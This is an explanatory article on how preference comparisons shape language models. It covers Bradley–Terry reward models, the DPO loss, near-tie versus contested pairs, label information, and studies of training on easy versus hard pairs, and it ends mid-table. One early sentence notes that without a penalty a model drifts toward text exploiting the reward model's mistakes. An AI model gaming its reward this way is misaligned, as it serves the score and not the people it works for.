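# Which preference comparisons shape an AI model: easy, ambiguous and contested pairs

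## What is a preference comparison, and what makes one easy, ambiguous or contested?

A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking which response is better. The annotator who supplies the label may be a person or another model. Researchers call the better response "chosen", the other "rejected", and the whole record a pair. Developers use pairs to shape how a language model answers people after it has learned to write. Collections of pairs are large, and SHP, a widely used public one, holds 385,000.

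*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, reproduces a typical pair from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many different models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Few people would hesitate over this pair, but many other pairs make people hesitate or disagree, and the label alone does not distinguish these cases.

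### From pairs to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses that people have written. Good examples are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct response. Comparing two candidate responses is much easier, so developers also use pairs of responses for training.

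In the standard procedure the SFT model writes two responses to each prompt and annotators pick one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those picks to give any response a score. It needs some rule connecting scores to picks, and nearly everyone uses the one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

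Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two responses, and r(x, A) is the reward, a number for how good A is as an answer to x. The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, called the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't be used to measure how good a response is in absolute terms.

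Training the reward model adjusts r to make the observed picks as probable as possible. During reinforcement learning, the language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and updates make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the language model's probabilities close to those it had after SFT. Without this penalty, the language model tends to drift towards text that exploits the reward model's mistakes.

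Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that everything sums to one. Turned around, that equation expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. What remains fits straight into the Bradley–Terry formula, and direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises the resulting loss, averaged over all pairs:

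Loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

The chosen response is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. The constant β is the penalty strength defined earlier, and log is the natural logarithm. The expression inside σ is the implicit gap, which is β times the difference between how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response and how much it has raised that of the rejected one.

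At the first step the two models are identical, so the implicit gap is 0 for every pair and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the implicit gap becomes 0.14 with β at 0.1. The predicted chance that the chosen response wins rises to 53%, and the loss falls to 0.63.

### Ten annotators and three pairs

Imagine ten annotators voting on three pairs. The votes are invented but the pairs are real.

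On the South African question all ten pick Ramaphosa. A 10–0 vote with a large reward gap makes this a clear-cut pair.

The next pair comes from a dataset that Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* A user proposes a game of taking turns adding sentences and asks whether the model is ready. One response begins "Sounds fun! I'm ready", the other "I'm ready! Let's do it", and both ask for the first sentence. The annotators hardly care which response they pick, and they split 5–5. This is a near-tie, a pair whose responses each annotator finds about equally good.

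The last pair uses a prompt from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) that asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects physical discipline, and the other lists some methods. Five annotators firmly prefer the first response and five firmly prefer the second. The vote is 5–5 again, but this pair is contested, meaning that people hold firm and opposite preferences about it.

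The two comparisons have identical tallies, so from the tallies alone the Bradley–Terry formula assigns both a reward gap of zero. Zero is a fair description of all ten people's preferences about the game, but of nobody's on the pet question. If five annotators have a personal gap of +3 and five have −3, each votes with their own camp 95% of the time, and the average is still 50%.

Collecting more anonymous forced choices would not explain why a vote is evenly split. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* with a model that describes each pair by its average lean, the lasting disagreement between people, and the share of reactions that are not strict preferences (ties, abstentions and refusals). Anonymous forced choices determine only the average lean, so an even vote could come from similar people who answer inconsistently, people who are permanently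 divided, or people who have no preference but have to choose.

The questionnaire can recover the rest if it shows the same pair to the same annotator twice and allows people to abstain. Repeats help because the rate at which two different annotators disagree, minus the rate at which one annotator contradicts themselves, equals half of the lasting disagreement. For the game, both rates are 50%, so the difference is zero. For the pet question, different annotators still disagree 50% of the time, but each contradicts themselves only about 9% of the time. Repeats do not distinguish a noisy preference from an absent one, so annotators also need the option to abstain.

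The proof assumes that an indifferent person chooses at random each time, with equal odds and independently of earlier choices. Real people may have habits, and someone who always settles ties in favour of the longer response would appear under this test to have a firm preference. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on synthetic data, so their work shows what cannot be learned from tallies but leaves open how often each situation arises. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar impossibility result for most practical estimation methods, but its remedy is somewhat less demanding, since it only requires knowing that two labels came from the same person, even if they concern different prompts.

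A single person can also be torn between two options. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) contrasts choosing whether to save an old sandwich or a plastic bag from a runaway trolley with choosing whether to save your mother or a thousand people. A person is indifferent in the first case and has strong, conflicting priorities in the second, where a forced choice may be just as arbitrary. Comparisons like the second can look like near-ties in the data, although their stakes are closer to those of a contested pair.

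Some datasets collect ties, but processing can still erase the difference between indifference and disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts each tie as half a vote for each side, so a pair that ten annotators all call a tie gets the same label, 0.5, as a pair that splits them 5–5.

Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response is an easier but rougher way to separate the cases. Zhang and colleagues used it on two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who marked their preferred response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who scored each response from 1 to 5; a gap of at least two points counted as a significant preference. After setting aside pairs where everyone's preference was slight or absent, annotators disagreed about the winner on 39% of MultiPref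 pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. These pairs are the closest here to contested ones. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so anyone training on that release would have seen few of them.

### Careless labels

Votes also split because annotators are tired, rushed or not reading. If four of the ten people voting on the South African question click at random, the expected result is 8–2, the same tally as if two people had really preferred the other answer. Careless annotators also get clear-cut pairs wrong, while indifferent ones waver only on near-ties. Attention checks rely on this difference.

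*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the study kept only the "much better" ones for testing models. The sample is tiny, but the pattern is what one would expect if weak preferences are close to random even in attentive people.

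Instability may extend beyond a few bad annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores in more than half of the cases where they had rated two similar prompts. Some of those conflicts could be reasonable, since the prompts were not identical. The experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) are harder to dismiss, because annotators failed to notice when the experimenters had swapped their stated preference for the opposite one.

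### Five yardsticks of difficulty

Studies that compare "easy" and "hard" pairs rarely collect repeated votes. Instead, they sort pairs by a computed score, and not all of them use the same kind of score.

| Yardstick | Where the number comes from | Hard means |
|---|---|---|
| Rating gap | A person or strong model rates each response; subtract | The ratings are close |
| Explicit gap | A separate reward model scores each response; subtract | The scores are close |
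| Implicit gap | A trained model's own probabilities for the two responses | The gap is small, or negative |
| Held-out loss | The DPO loss on this pair, from a model trained on other pairs | The loss is high |
| Annotator agreement | Several people's votes | The vote is split |

A rating gap is one kind of explicit gap, since both come from a judge outside the model in training. Held-out loss is the implicit gap put through the DPO formula, computed with a model that has never trained on that pair. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured it by splitting a dataset in half at random, training a model on each half, scoring the opposite half, and repeating this three times. They used it as a substitute that takes less compute than the "learned step", which is the point in training after which a model keeps the implicit gap above a set threshold. The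 two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.93.

One pair from Huang and colleagues shows how much the measures can disagree. The prompt gives the plot of the film *Zulu Dawn*, asks what Zulu soldiers are called, and instructs the model to output "No answer" if the plot does not contain the answer. It doesn't, so "No answer" is correct. The reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points higher, so the wrong answer became the chosen response in the dataset. The language model's own probabilities favoured "No answer" by 5.5.

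This is an easy pair by explicit gap, with an obvious winner. Its difficulty by implicit gap depends on whether the sign is kept. Huang and colleagues define the implicit gap as an absolute value, and 5.5 is large, so the pair counts as easy. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) keeps the sign, and −5.5 would put the pair among the hardest. A DPO loss computed from that gap would also be about 5.5, eight times the loss at a gap of zero. Ten attentive people who read the plot would probably vote 10–0 against the label.

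Different measures of the gap between two responses agree only loosely, and the *Zulu Dawn* pair is an extreme case. On UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak correlation between explicit and implicit gaps. Some pairs with large positive implicit gaps had strongly negative explicit ones. Implicit gaps from two models of different sizes, however, agreed well. Gao and colleagues sorted pairs into easy, medium and difficult by held-out loss and found that the three groups overlapped heavily in both reward-model gaps and GPT-4 rating gaps.

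Hard-to-learn pairs, which a trained model still ranks wrongly or only barely correctly, need their own name because they are not always near-ties or contested. Two examples from Gao and colleagues are neither. One, from the edge of a 7-billion-parameter model's ability, is the sum 62944725 + 438869736559012. The chosen response is correct and the rejected one is wrong, which anyone could check with a calculator. In the other, which is among their very hardest examples, the chosen response is effusive about the World Cup and the rejected response is the single word "Yes", which was probably correct.

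### What "signal" can mean

Papers on this subject often claim that one kind of pair carries more "signal" or is more "informative". They use these words in at least four senses, and later sections sort the evidence by sense.

One sense is the size of the training update. DPO weights each pair's update by σ(−implicit gap), which is one half when the gap is zero and shrinks as the model learns to rank the responses correctly. Qi and colleagues argue on this basis that small-gap pairs give the strongest learning signal. They set aside negative gaps as undesirable, but the weight keeps rising towards 1 as the gap falls below zero, and reaches 0.996 at a gap of −5.5. By this measure the *Zulu Dawn* pair gives nearly the strongest signal possible, even though it trains the model towards a wrong answer.

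Statisticians usually use "information" to mean how much a label narrows down the unknown reward function. Liu and colleagues measure it with Fisher information, which is low for pairs whose label is nearly certain in advance.

Most experimenters mean higher benchmark scores. They train one model on the selected pairs and another on a comparison set, then see which scores higher, typically on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to 805 prompts. The result depends on the benchmark. When Gao and colleagues dropped the half of UltraFeedback with the highest held-out loss, win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose. But one model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell to 14.5%, from 30.4% with ordinary DPO. They attribute the fall partly to the loss of mathematical pairs and partly to answers in the wrong format.

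The remaining sense is change in expressed values, meaning whether the trained model takes a different stance on questions whose answers depend on what people care about. The relevant property of a pair is its value gap, which is how far apart its two responses stand on such a question. A pair that sets a concise answer against one full of giggling and emojis can have a huge reward gap and no value gap. The pet-discipline pair has a wide value gap, but its reward gap averaged over the ten annotators is zero. If the dataset had kept only one annotator's label, the pair would appear in it as an ordinary win for that annotator's camp.

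## How much can a single comparison teach, in theory?

A pair teaches a model by changing its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Under DPO, the size of that change follows from the loss. The loss on one pair is −log σ(h), where h is the implicit gap, and its derivative with respect to h is −σ(−h). Since h depends on the parameters through the log-probabilities of the two responses, the chain rule gives the step that training takes on the pair:

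Step ∝ β σ(−h) [ ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x) ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The bracket therefore makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the weight σ(−h) sets how strongly. The weight is 0.05 if the model ranks the pair correctly with a gap of 3, 0.5 if the gap is zero, and 0.95 if the model ranks the pair wrongly with a gap of 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version of the method without the weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

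Qi and colleagues' argument that ties give the largest updates therefore holds only when no pairs are wrongly ranked, yet their selection procedure puts wrongly ranked pairs first. They usually sort by gaps from a different model that has already had preference training. The model trained on the selected pairs starts with a gap of zero on all of them, so its first step gives the question about South Africa's president the same weight, one half, as the near-tie about the sentence game.

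The size of the step depends on the bracket as well as the weight. If two responses have almost the same text, raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other largely cancel out, so the bracket is small whatever the weight.

Steps can also cancel between annotators. Take two responses A and B, let p be the probability that an annotator prefers A, and let q be the model's current prediction of p. A vote for A pushes the model towards A with weight 1 − q, and a vote for B pushes it back with weight q. The average push is

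p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

At the start of training, q is 0.5. The ten votes on the South African question all push the same way, so the average push is 0.5. Each vote on the sentence game pushes just as hard, but five go each way, so the average is zero. The votes on pet discipline also cancel, even though every voter had a firm view. Many datasets contain only one label per pair, so votes can cancel only across similar pairs. If the model can tell those pairs apart, it may memorise which response happened to win.

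### The information in a label

A comparison can produce a large step yet provide little statistical information. If g is the unknown reward gap, A wins with probability p = σ(g). A vote is coded as y = 1 if A wins and y = 0 if B wins, so its log-probability changes with g at the rate y − p. Fisher information is the average square of that rate, which equals p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when A and B are equally likely to win and approaches zero as the outcome becomes certain.

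After n independent votes, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). A hundred votes measure a gap near zero to within about 0.2, but a gap of 3 only to within about 0.5. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compare a pair with a predictable result to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's skill.

The table applies the Bradley–Terry formula to three gaps.

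| True gap | Annotators who prefer the better response | Fisher information per label | Labels needed for a majority to be right 95% of the time | Reward lost by picking the worse response | Reward the first label saves over a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | about 270 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | about 10 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 1 | 3 | 1.36 |

The label counts use the normal approximation to the binomial distribution. An exact calculation for an odd number of voters gives 11 in the middle row. For small gaps the count is roughly 10.8/g², so halving the gap quadruples the number of labels. The last column compares tossing a coin with following a single label when nothing else is known about the responses. On average, a coin toss loses g/2, because it picks the worse response half the time, and following the label loses g(1 − p).

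Per label, the near-tie gives more than five times as much Fisher information as the clear-cut pair, yet its first label saves less than a hundredth as much reward. The two measures differ because Fisher information concerns the size of the reward gap, whereas choosing between two responses requires only its sign. An error of 2 could give a gap of 0.2 the wrong sign, but not a gap of 3. Settling the order of the near-tie takes about 270 labels, and getting it wrong would lose only 0.2 in reward.

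These savings assume the chooser starts with no idea which response is better. If a model already ranks the clear-cut pair correctly, another label on it saves nothing.

### What carries over to other pairs

A reward model does not estimate every pair separately. It computes a list of numbers, called features, from each response and gives each feature a weight, so a label on one pair affects its scores for others. Liu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both give the information that a label carries about those weights. With a single feature it is

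p(1 − p) × (difference between the two responses in that feature)²

With many features, the square becomes a matrix. A useful pair needs an uncertain outcome and two responses that really differ. Shen and colleagues recommend pairs with moderate reward gaps and varied features.

Exact ties can be useless, as the case of a single feature shows. Suppose the reward is a weight times how polite a response is. Two responses can then tie only if they are equally polite, and comparing them gives no information about the weight. If the true weight is 1, the three gaps in the table give 0.01, 0.20 and 0.41 units of information about it, so the near-tie is the least informative of the three pairs. The information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where 92% of annotators agree.

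When the reward depends on several features, a tie can be informative again. If people like a long, thorough answer exactly as much as a short, clear one, we can infer how much weight they give thoroughness relative to brevity. We cannot infer how much either matters in absolute terms, because doubling every weight would leave the pair tied. Near-ties therefore give a precise estimate of the reward gap between their two answers and help determine the relative weights of features, but estimating the overall scale of the reward requires pairs with larger gaps.

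Near-ties also need fewer labels each when they share features. If 270 near-ties all differ by the same amount in the same feature, one label on each is as informative as 270 labels on a single pair. Small preferences that recur across many prompts, such as a slight liking for longer answers, are therefore much easier to learn than one would expect from the table.

### When the order of a near-tie matters

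Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for using labels on near-ties. They aim to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair, with high probability and as few labels as possible. For each pair, they divide the uncertainty in the estimated gap between the two responses by the size of the true gap, and they allocate labels to make the largest of these ratios as small as possible. A small gap makes the ratio large, so near-ties tend to take up most of the labels.

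Suppose the confidence interval for one gap runs from 1 to 5 and the interval for another runs from −0.2 to 0.4. The first interval is much wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the next label should help settle the sign of the second gap. A label on another pair with related features can also narrow that gap's interval. The theory assumes that no gap is exactly zero, because no number of labels could establish the order of a true tie.

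Zhao and Jun contrast this goal with "suboptimality", a measure from earlier work. Suboptimality is the reward lost when a model picks something other than the best response, taken at the prompt where that loss is largest. They object that a reward model could identify the best of three responses, put the other two in the wrong order, and still get a perfect score. The objection is fair because a reward model has to score many mediocre responses during reinforcement learning and should rank them sensibly. But their own goal counts every wrong order equally, whether the two rewards differ by 0.2 or 3, which is largely why near-ties look so valuable under it.

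### Doubt that more labels would remove

A model may predict that each response has a 50% chance of being preferred because it has learned that annotators are evenly split, or because it has not learned which response they prefer. More labels help only in the second case.

The standard way to separate the two uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, sets out the usual decomposition:

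Total uncertainty about a label = uncertainty that would remain if one knew the truth + information that the label gives about the truth

Researchers call the first part aleatoric, or irreducible, and the second epistemic, or reducible. *RewardUQ* (2026) applies the split to preferences by treating the randomness of annotators' votes as irreducible and uncertainty about the reward model as reducible.

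Suppose a model correctly predicts that annotators are evenly split on a pair. The next label has one bit of uncertainty, all of it irreducible. Now suppose the model correctly predicts that 95% of annotators agree about a different pair, but gives each response a 50% chance of being the one they prefer. The next label again has one bit of uncertainty, but only 0.29 bits are irreducible. The other 0.71 bits come from uncertainty about which response the majority prefers, which the model can learn. After a single label, it would be 95% confident that the majority prefers the chosen response, up from 50%.

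The best pair to label, then, is one that annotators are sure of but the model is not. The average push p − q is also large when annotators agree and the model has not yet learned their preference. Such a pair is hard to recognise before annotators have labelled it. Shen and colleagues calculate p(1 − p) using the model's own prediction for p, which gives 0.25 for both pairs in the example. Only the feature term, which favours kinds of difference that the data has not covered, could then distinguish them.

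Whether uncertainty is irreducible also depends on what we record. *JUCAL* (2026), which concerns classification in general, recommends collecting more labels when reducible uncertainty dominates and measuring more about each case when irreducible uncertainty does. For the pet-discipline pair, the obvious thing to measure is which camp each annotator belongs to, since knowing this moves the forecast of their vote from 50% to 95%. No such fact about the annotators would help with the sentence game.

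Young proves that this dependence is unavoidable. In the proof's central example, every training label comes from one type of question and is a fair coin flip, while a hidden bit determines the answer to another type. A million more labels of the first type would not reduce the uncertainty about the bit, but a single label of the second type would remove it. Anonymous votes on an evenly split pair have the same limitation, so it helps to ask the same people twice.

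Practitioners often estimate reducible uncertainty by measuring how much several separately trained copies of a model disagree. Young shows that this disagreement can fall to zero while the uncertainty about the hidden bit remains, because the copies all learned the same thing from the same uninformative data. Rules for choosing pairs that rely on such estimates have the same problem.

### The case for large gaps

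Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion from the Fisher analysis. They argue that DPO converges faster on pairs with large, consistent gaps, meaning pairs on which the annotators' preference and the model's own probabilities both show a wide margin. Their theorem limits how large the gradient, the slope of the loss that training descends, can remain over a run. In simplified form it reads

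Smallest squared gradient during training ≤ a + b(1 − cγ)

Here γ is the share of response pairs with large gaps in both senses. The constants a and b depend on the training set-up. The value of c lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the threshold for calling a gap large. If the threshold is an implicit gap of 3, c is 0.955. If half the pairs are above that threshold, the factor in brackets falls from 1 to 0.52.

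The reason is the curvature of the loss, −log σ(h). Its second derivative is σ(h)σ(−h), which is p(1 − p) again, this time calculated from the model's prediction. When this is small, the slope changes slowly and training is less likely to overshoot. A small p(1 − p) means both that a label carries little information and that the loss is easy to descend.

The two analyses also define success differently. Su and colleagues want the gradient to shrink, while Qi and colleagues treat a large gradient as a sign that a pair is worth training on. A small gradient is a reasonable sign that training has settled, but a model also has small gradients on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin, and it has little left to learn from them.

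Su and colleagues also count training steps and ignore the number of labels, whereas the Fisher analysis measures what each extra label adds. They give every combination of prompt and response its own adjustable number, so nothing the model learns about one prompt carries over to another. In a model with shared features, a pair is valuable partly because it teaches the model about other pairs, an effect their theorem does not include.

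The theorem also doesn't fully support the advice Su and colleagues draw from it. Every implicit gap is zero when training starts, so γ is zero and the bound offers no advantage until the model has learned many of the large gaps. Their definition of a consistent pair uses absolute values, so it includes pairs that the model confidently ranks in the wrong order.

The result about choosing pairs also contains a slip. Su and colleagues multiply the sampling rate of large-gap pairs by μ and say that this tightens the bound. But they restrict μ to values between 0 and 1, which makes large-gap pairs rarer than under uniform sampling. In the example above, setting μ to 0.5 raises the factor from 0.52 to 0.76. The bound tightens only if μ is above 1; at 1.5, the factor would be 0.28.

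With that correction, the theorem gives some support for using large-gap pairs when the labels already exist and the aim is a fast, stable training run. It doesn't justify paying annotators for more labels on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

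## Do clear-cut or close pairs train the better model?

In most experiments, models train better on clear-cut pairs, or at least on pairs that they learn easily. Four studies supply most of the evidence. Easier pairs gave better models in three of them, and in the fourth, the hardest tenth of a dataset trained models about as well as the whole dataset. All four measure how pairs affect benchmark scores, but they define difficulty differently and compare their selected pairs with different alternatives, so the three-to-one count is weak evidence for easier pairs.

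### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues first checked whether a pair's difficulty stays the same across training runs. They trained four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters ten times each, on different samples of UltraFeedback, and recorded when the model in each run learned to rank each of 300 held-out pairs correctly. The order in which a model learned the pairs was much the same in every run, and it was largely similar across models.

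The main experiment used four SFT models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, trained with DPO on UltraFeedback and on Argilla-7k, a smaller and cleaner dataset. Each model was trained in three ways: on every pair in random order, on every pair sorted from lowest to highest held-out loss, and on only the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback pairs or 60% of Argilla-7k pairs, in random order. A reward model then compared the trained models' answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

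All four models did better when trained on the easy pairs alone than on the full dataset. In the sorted runs, win rates fell once training reached the hard pairs, by 9.4% on average for UltraFeedback. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs rather than from the order of the easy ones.

Hard pairs may hurt training because many of them have the wrong label. To test this, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of Argilla-7k and trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the result. Performance still dropped, and they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. But the experiment only rules out that most of the hard labels were wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping them all would leave 70% wrong. The experiment also used the cleaner of the two datasets, although hard pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback,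 which has known labelling errors.

A second experiment supports their conclusion better. They used a reward model to find the UltraFeedback labels that looked wrong and flipped only those. Mistral's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.5% to 13.1%, whereas removing the hardest half of the pairs raised it to 28.9%. Unless the reward model missed most of the errors, label noise explains only a small part of the gain. Changing the learning rate did not prevent the drop in performance, and neither did mixing random pairs into every batch to introduce the hard ones more gradually.

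Gao and colleagues think that hard pairs exceed what a model of a given size can learn. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-7k, ten times each, adding pairs from easy to hard, and fitted a curve to find where the win rate peaked. It peaked at the easiest 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion model and 81% for the 14-billion model. At that rate, the best share would reach 100% between 50 and 75 billion parameters, and larger models would gain nothing from leaving out hard pairs. Three sizes from one model family are weak evidence for this forecast, but the trend matters because the leading models are probably far larger than these.

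Difficulty also depends somewhat on the model. Pairs that were easy for a small Qwen model were usually easy for a larger one, but a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with a difficulty ordering computed from a 3-billion-parameter model than with its own.

### Narrower gaps, lower scores

A pair with a high held-out loss is not necessarily close, so these results do not directly compare wide gaps with narrow ones. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They divided UltraFeedback into three bands by rating gap, drew 5,000 pairs at random from each, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each sample with DPO. AlpacaEval 2 win rates fell as the gap narrowed. The three samples were the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference, as it might when a filtered dataset is compared with a full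 one.

Training loss also fell faster on the wide-gap pairs, and the model ended with larger implicit gaps on them. This is weak additional evidence that wide gaps train a better model, since we would expect a model to fit obvious preferences quickly whether or not it learned anything useful from them.

Pang and colleagues also trained models on 2,000 pairs whose two responses had identical ratings, the closest to a near-tie that those ratings allow. They did this once with pairs of good responses and once with pairs of poor ones. Llama's win rate dropped from 10.2% before this training to 6.3% with the good pairs and 7.6% with the poor ones. Mistral's rose from 1.2% to 2.4% and 1.9%, respectively. We would expect roughly this if the labels on tied pairs are arbitrary, because the updates then cancel on average and leave mostly noise.

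Ratings can be wrong, however, so a pair with a narrow rating gap may have a clear winner. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues addressed this in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR. They assumed access to an oracle reward model, whose scores count as the truth, so the size of each gap was known. They then compared easy and hard pairs in training reward models, in DPO, and in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several responses to the same prompt against one another.

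Easier pairs led to better performance in all three settings, most clearly for smaller base models. The advantage remained when Wibisono and colleagues made the reward estimates noisy. Training on only the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on all of them. These results are the strongest evidence here that a wide gap itself helps, because uncertainty about the true gap cannot explain them.

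The oracle also limits how far the finding extends. It uses a single reward function, so every pair except an exact tie has a correct answer, and no pair can be contested. The experiments provide some evidence about the South African question and the sentence game, but none about pet discipline, where it would take at least two reward functions to represent the annotators' preferences.

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) also got better results in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* by filtering out the hardest and most ambiguous pairs during DPO. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, their method scored 34.8% higher on helpfulness than ordinary DPO. They say filtering helps because ambiguous pairs can dominate the updates when the starting model fits human preferences poorly.

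Pairs that human annotators find ambiguous seem to do much less damage than the hard pairs in Gao and colleagues' experiments. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) used MultiPref, whose annotators recorded how confident they were in each choice. Removing the pairs they were least confident about before DPO modestly improved results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding user requests, and on the version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for answer length. The uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell slightly.

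Easy pairs can also receive too much weight. *DA-DPO* (2026) studied models that handle images as well as text and found that ordinary DPO overfitted the easier pairs. This can happen because the DPO formula never reduces a pair's weight quite to zero. The paper's method gives the easier pairs less influence during training without removing the hard ones.

### Close pairs as examples to imitate

Close pairs did worst in their DPO experiment, but Pang and colleagues blame the training method and argue against discarding such pairs. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' likelihoods, so training can reduce it by making both responses less likely, provided the rejected one falls further. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and Pang and colleagues suspect that it is worst when the responses are very similar. SFT on the chosen response avoids the problem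 because it only trains the model to make that response more likely.

Their method, MixDPO, sorts pairs from the widest rating gap to the narrowest. It applies DPO until the gap drops below 0.5, then switches to SFT on the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs. The Llama model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 36.7% with MixDPO, compared with 16.8% with ordinary DPO. Its length-corrected win rate was 14.4%, compared with 9.4%.

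To isolate the effect of the last step, the researchers kept the DPO stage the same and varied only what they did with the close pairs afterwards. Training the model to imitate the chosen responses gave a better length-corrected win rate than dropping the pairs or continuing with DPO. The gain did not extend to every benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the Llama model won 20.4% of comparisons after ordinary DPO but 16.6% after MixDPO.

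The benefit also depended on imitating only a small share of the pairs:

| Training of the Llama model | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the initial SFT | 10.2% | 3.7% |
| DPO on all pairs | 16.8% | 9.4% |
| MixDPO, SFT where the gap is below 0.5 | 36.7% | 14.4% |
| MixDPO, SFT where the gap is below 1 | 25.5% | 6.5% |
| MixDPO, SFT where the gap is below 1.5 | 2.6% | 3.8% |

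In the last row, SFT on about half the dataset left the model with a lower win rate than it started with. SFT on all the chosen responses, without DPO, did even worse, at 1.7%. The choice of pairs also mattered. When Pang and colleagues swapped the closest tenth with the next closest tenth, the length-corrected rate fell to 8.7%, below that of ordinary DPO. When they chose pairs by a reward model's gaps instead, it was 7.1%.

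There is also reason to doubt that likelihood displacement explains the gain. Pang and colleagues tested four existing remedies for it, one that filters out pairs likely to cause displacement and three that change the DPO loss. All four produced lower win rates than ordinary DPO. Poor tuning might explain some of those results, but if displacement were the main problem with close pairs, at least one remedy should have helped.

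Even where MixDPO works, it is weak evidence that close comparisons are informative, because SFT never uses the rejected response. The label only decides which of two similarly rated texts the model imitates, and for a true near-tie the other text should work about as well. The result suggests that some of the chosen responses are good examples of writing. One way to test whether the comparisons matter is to train the model to imitate the rejected responses from the same pairs instead. If that worked equally well, the comparisons would have contributed nothing.

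### The hardest tenth

Qi and colleagues provide the main evidence for hard pairs. They computed implicit gaps with a preference-trained Llama 3 model, using its SFT version as the starting point, and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They then trained other models on these pairs: a 2-billion-parameter reward model and, using DPO, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They did this on four datasets, of which only SHP records human preferences.

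The reward-model columns below give accuracy on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The DPO columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Reward model: hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs | DPO: hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
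| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
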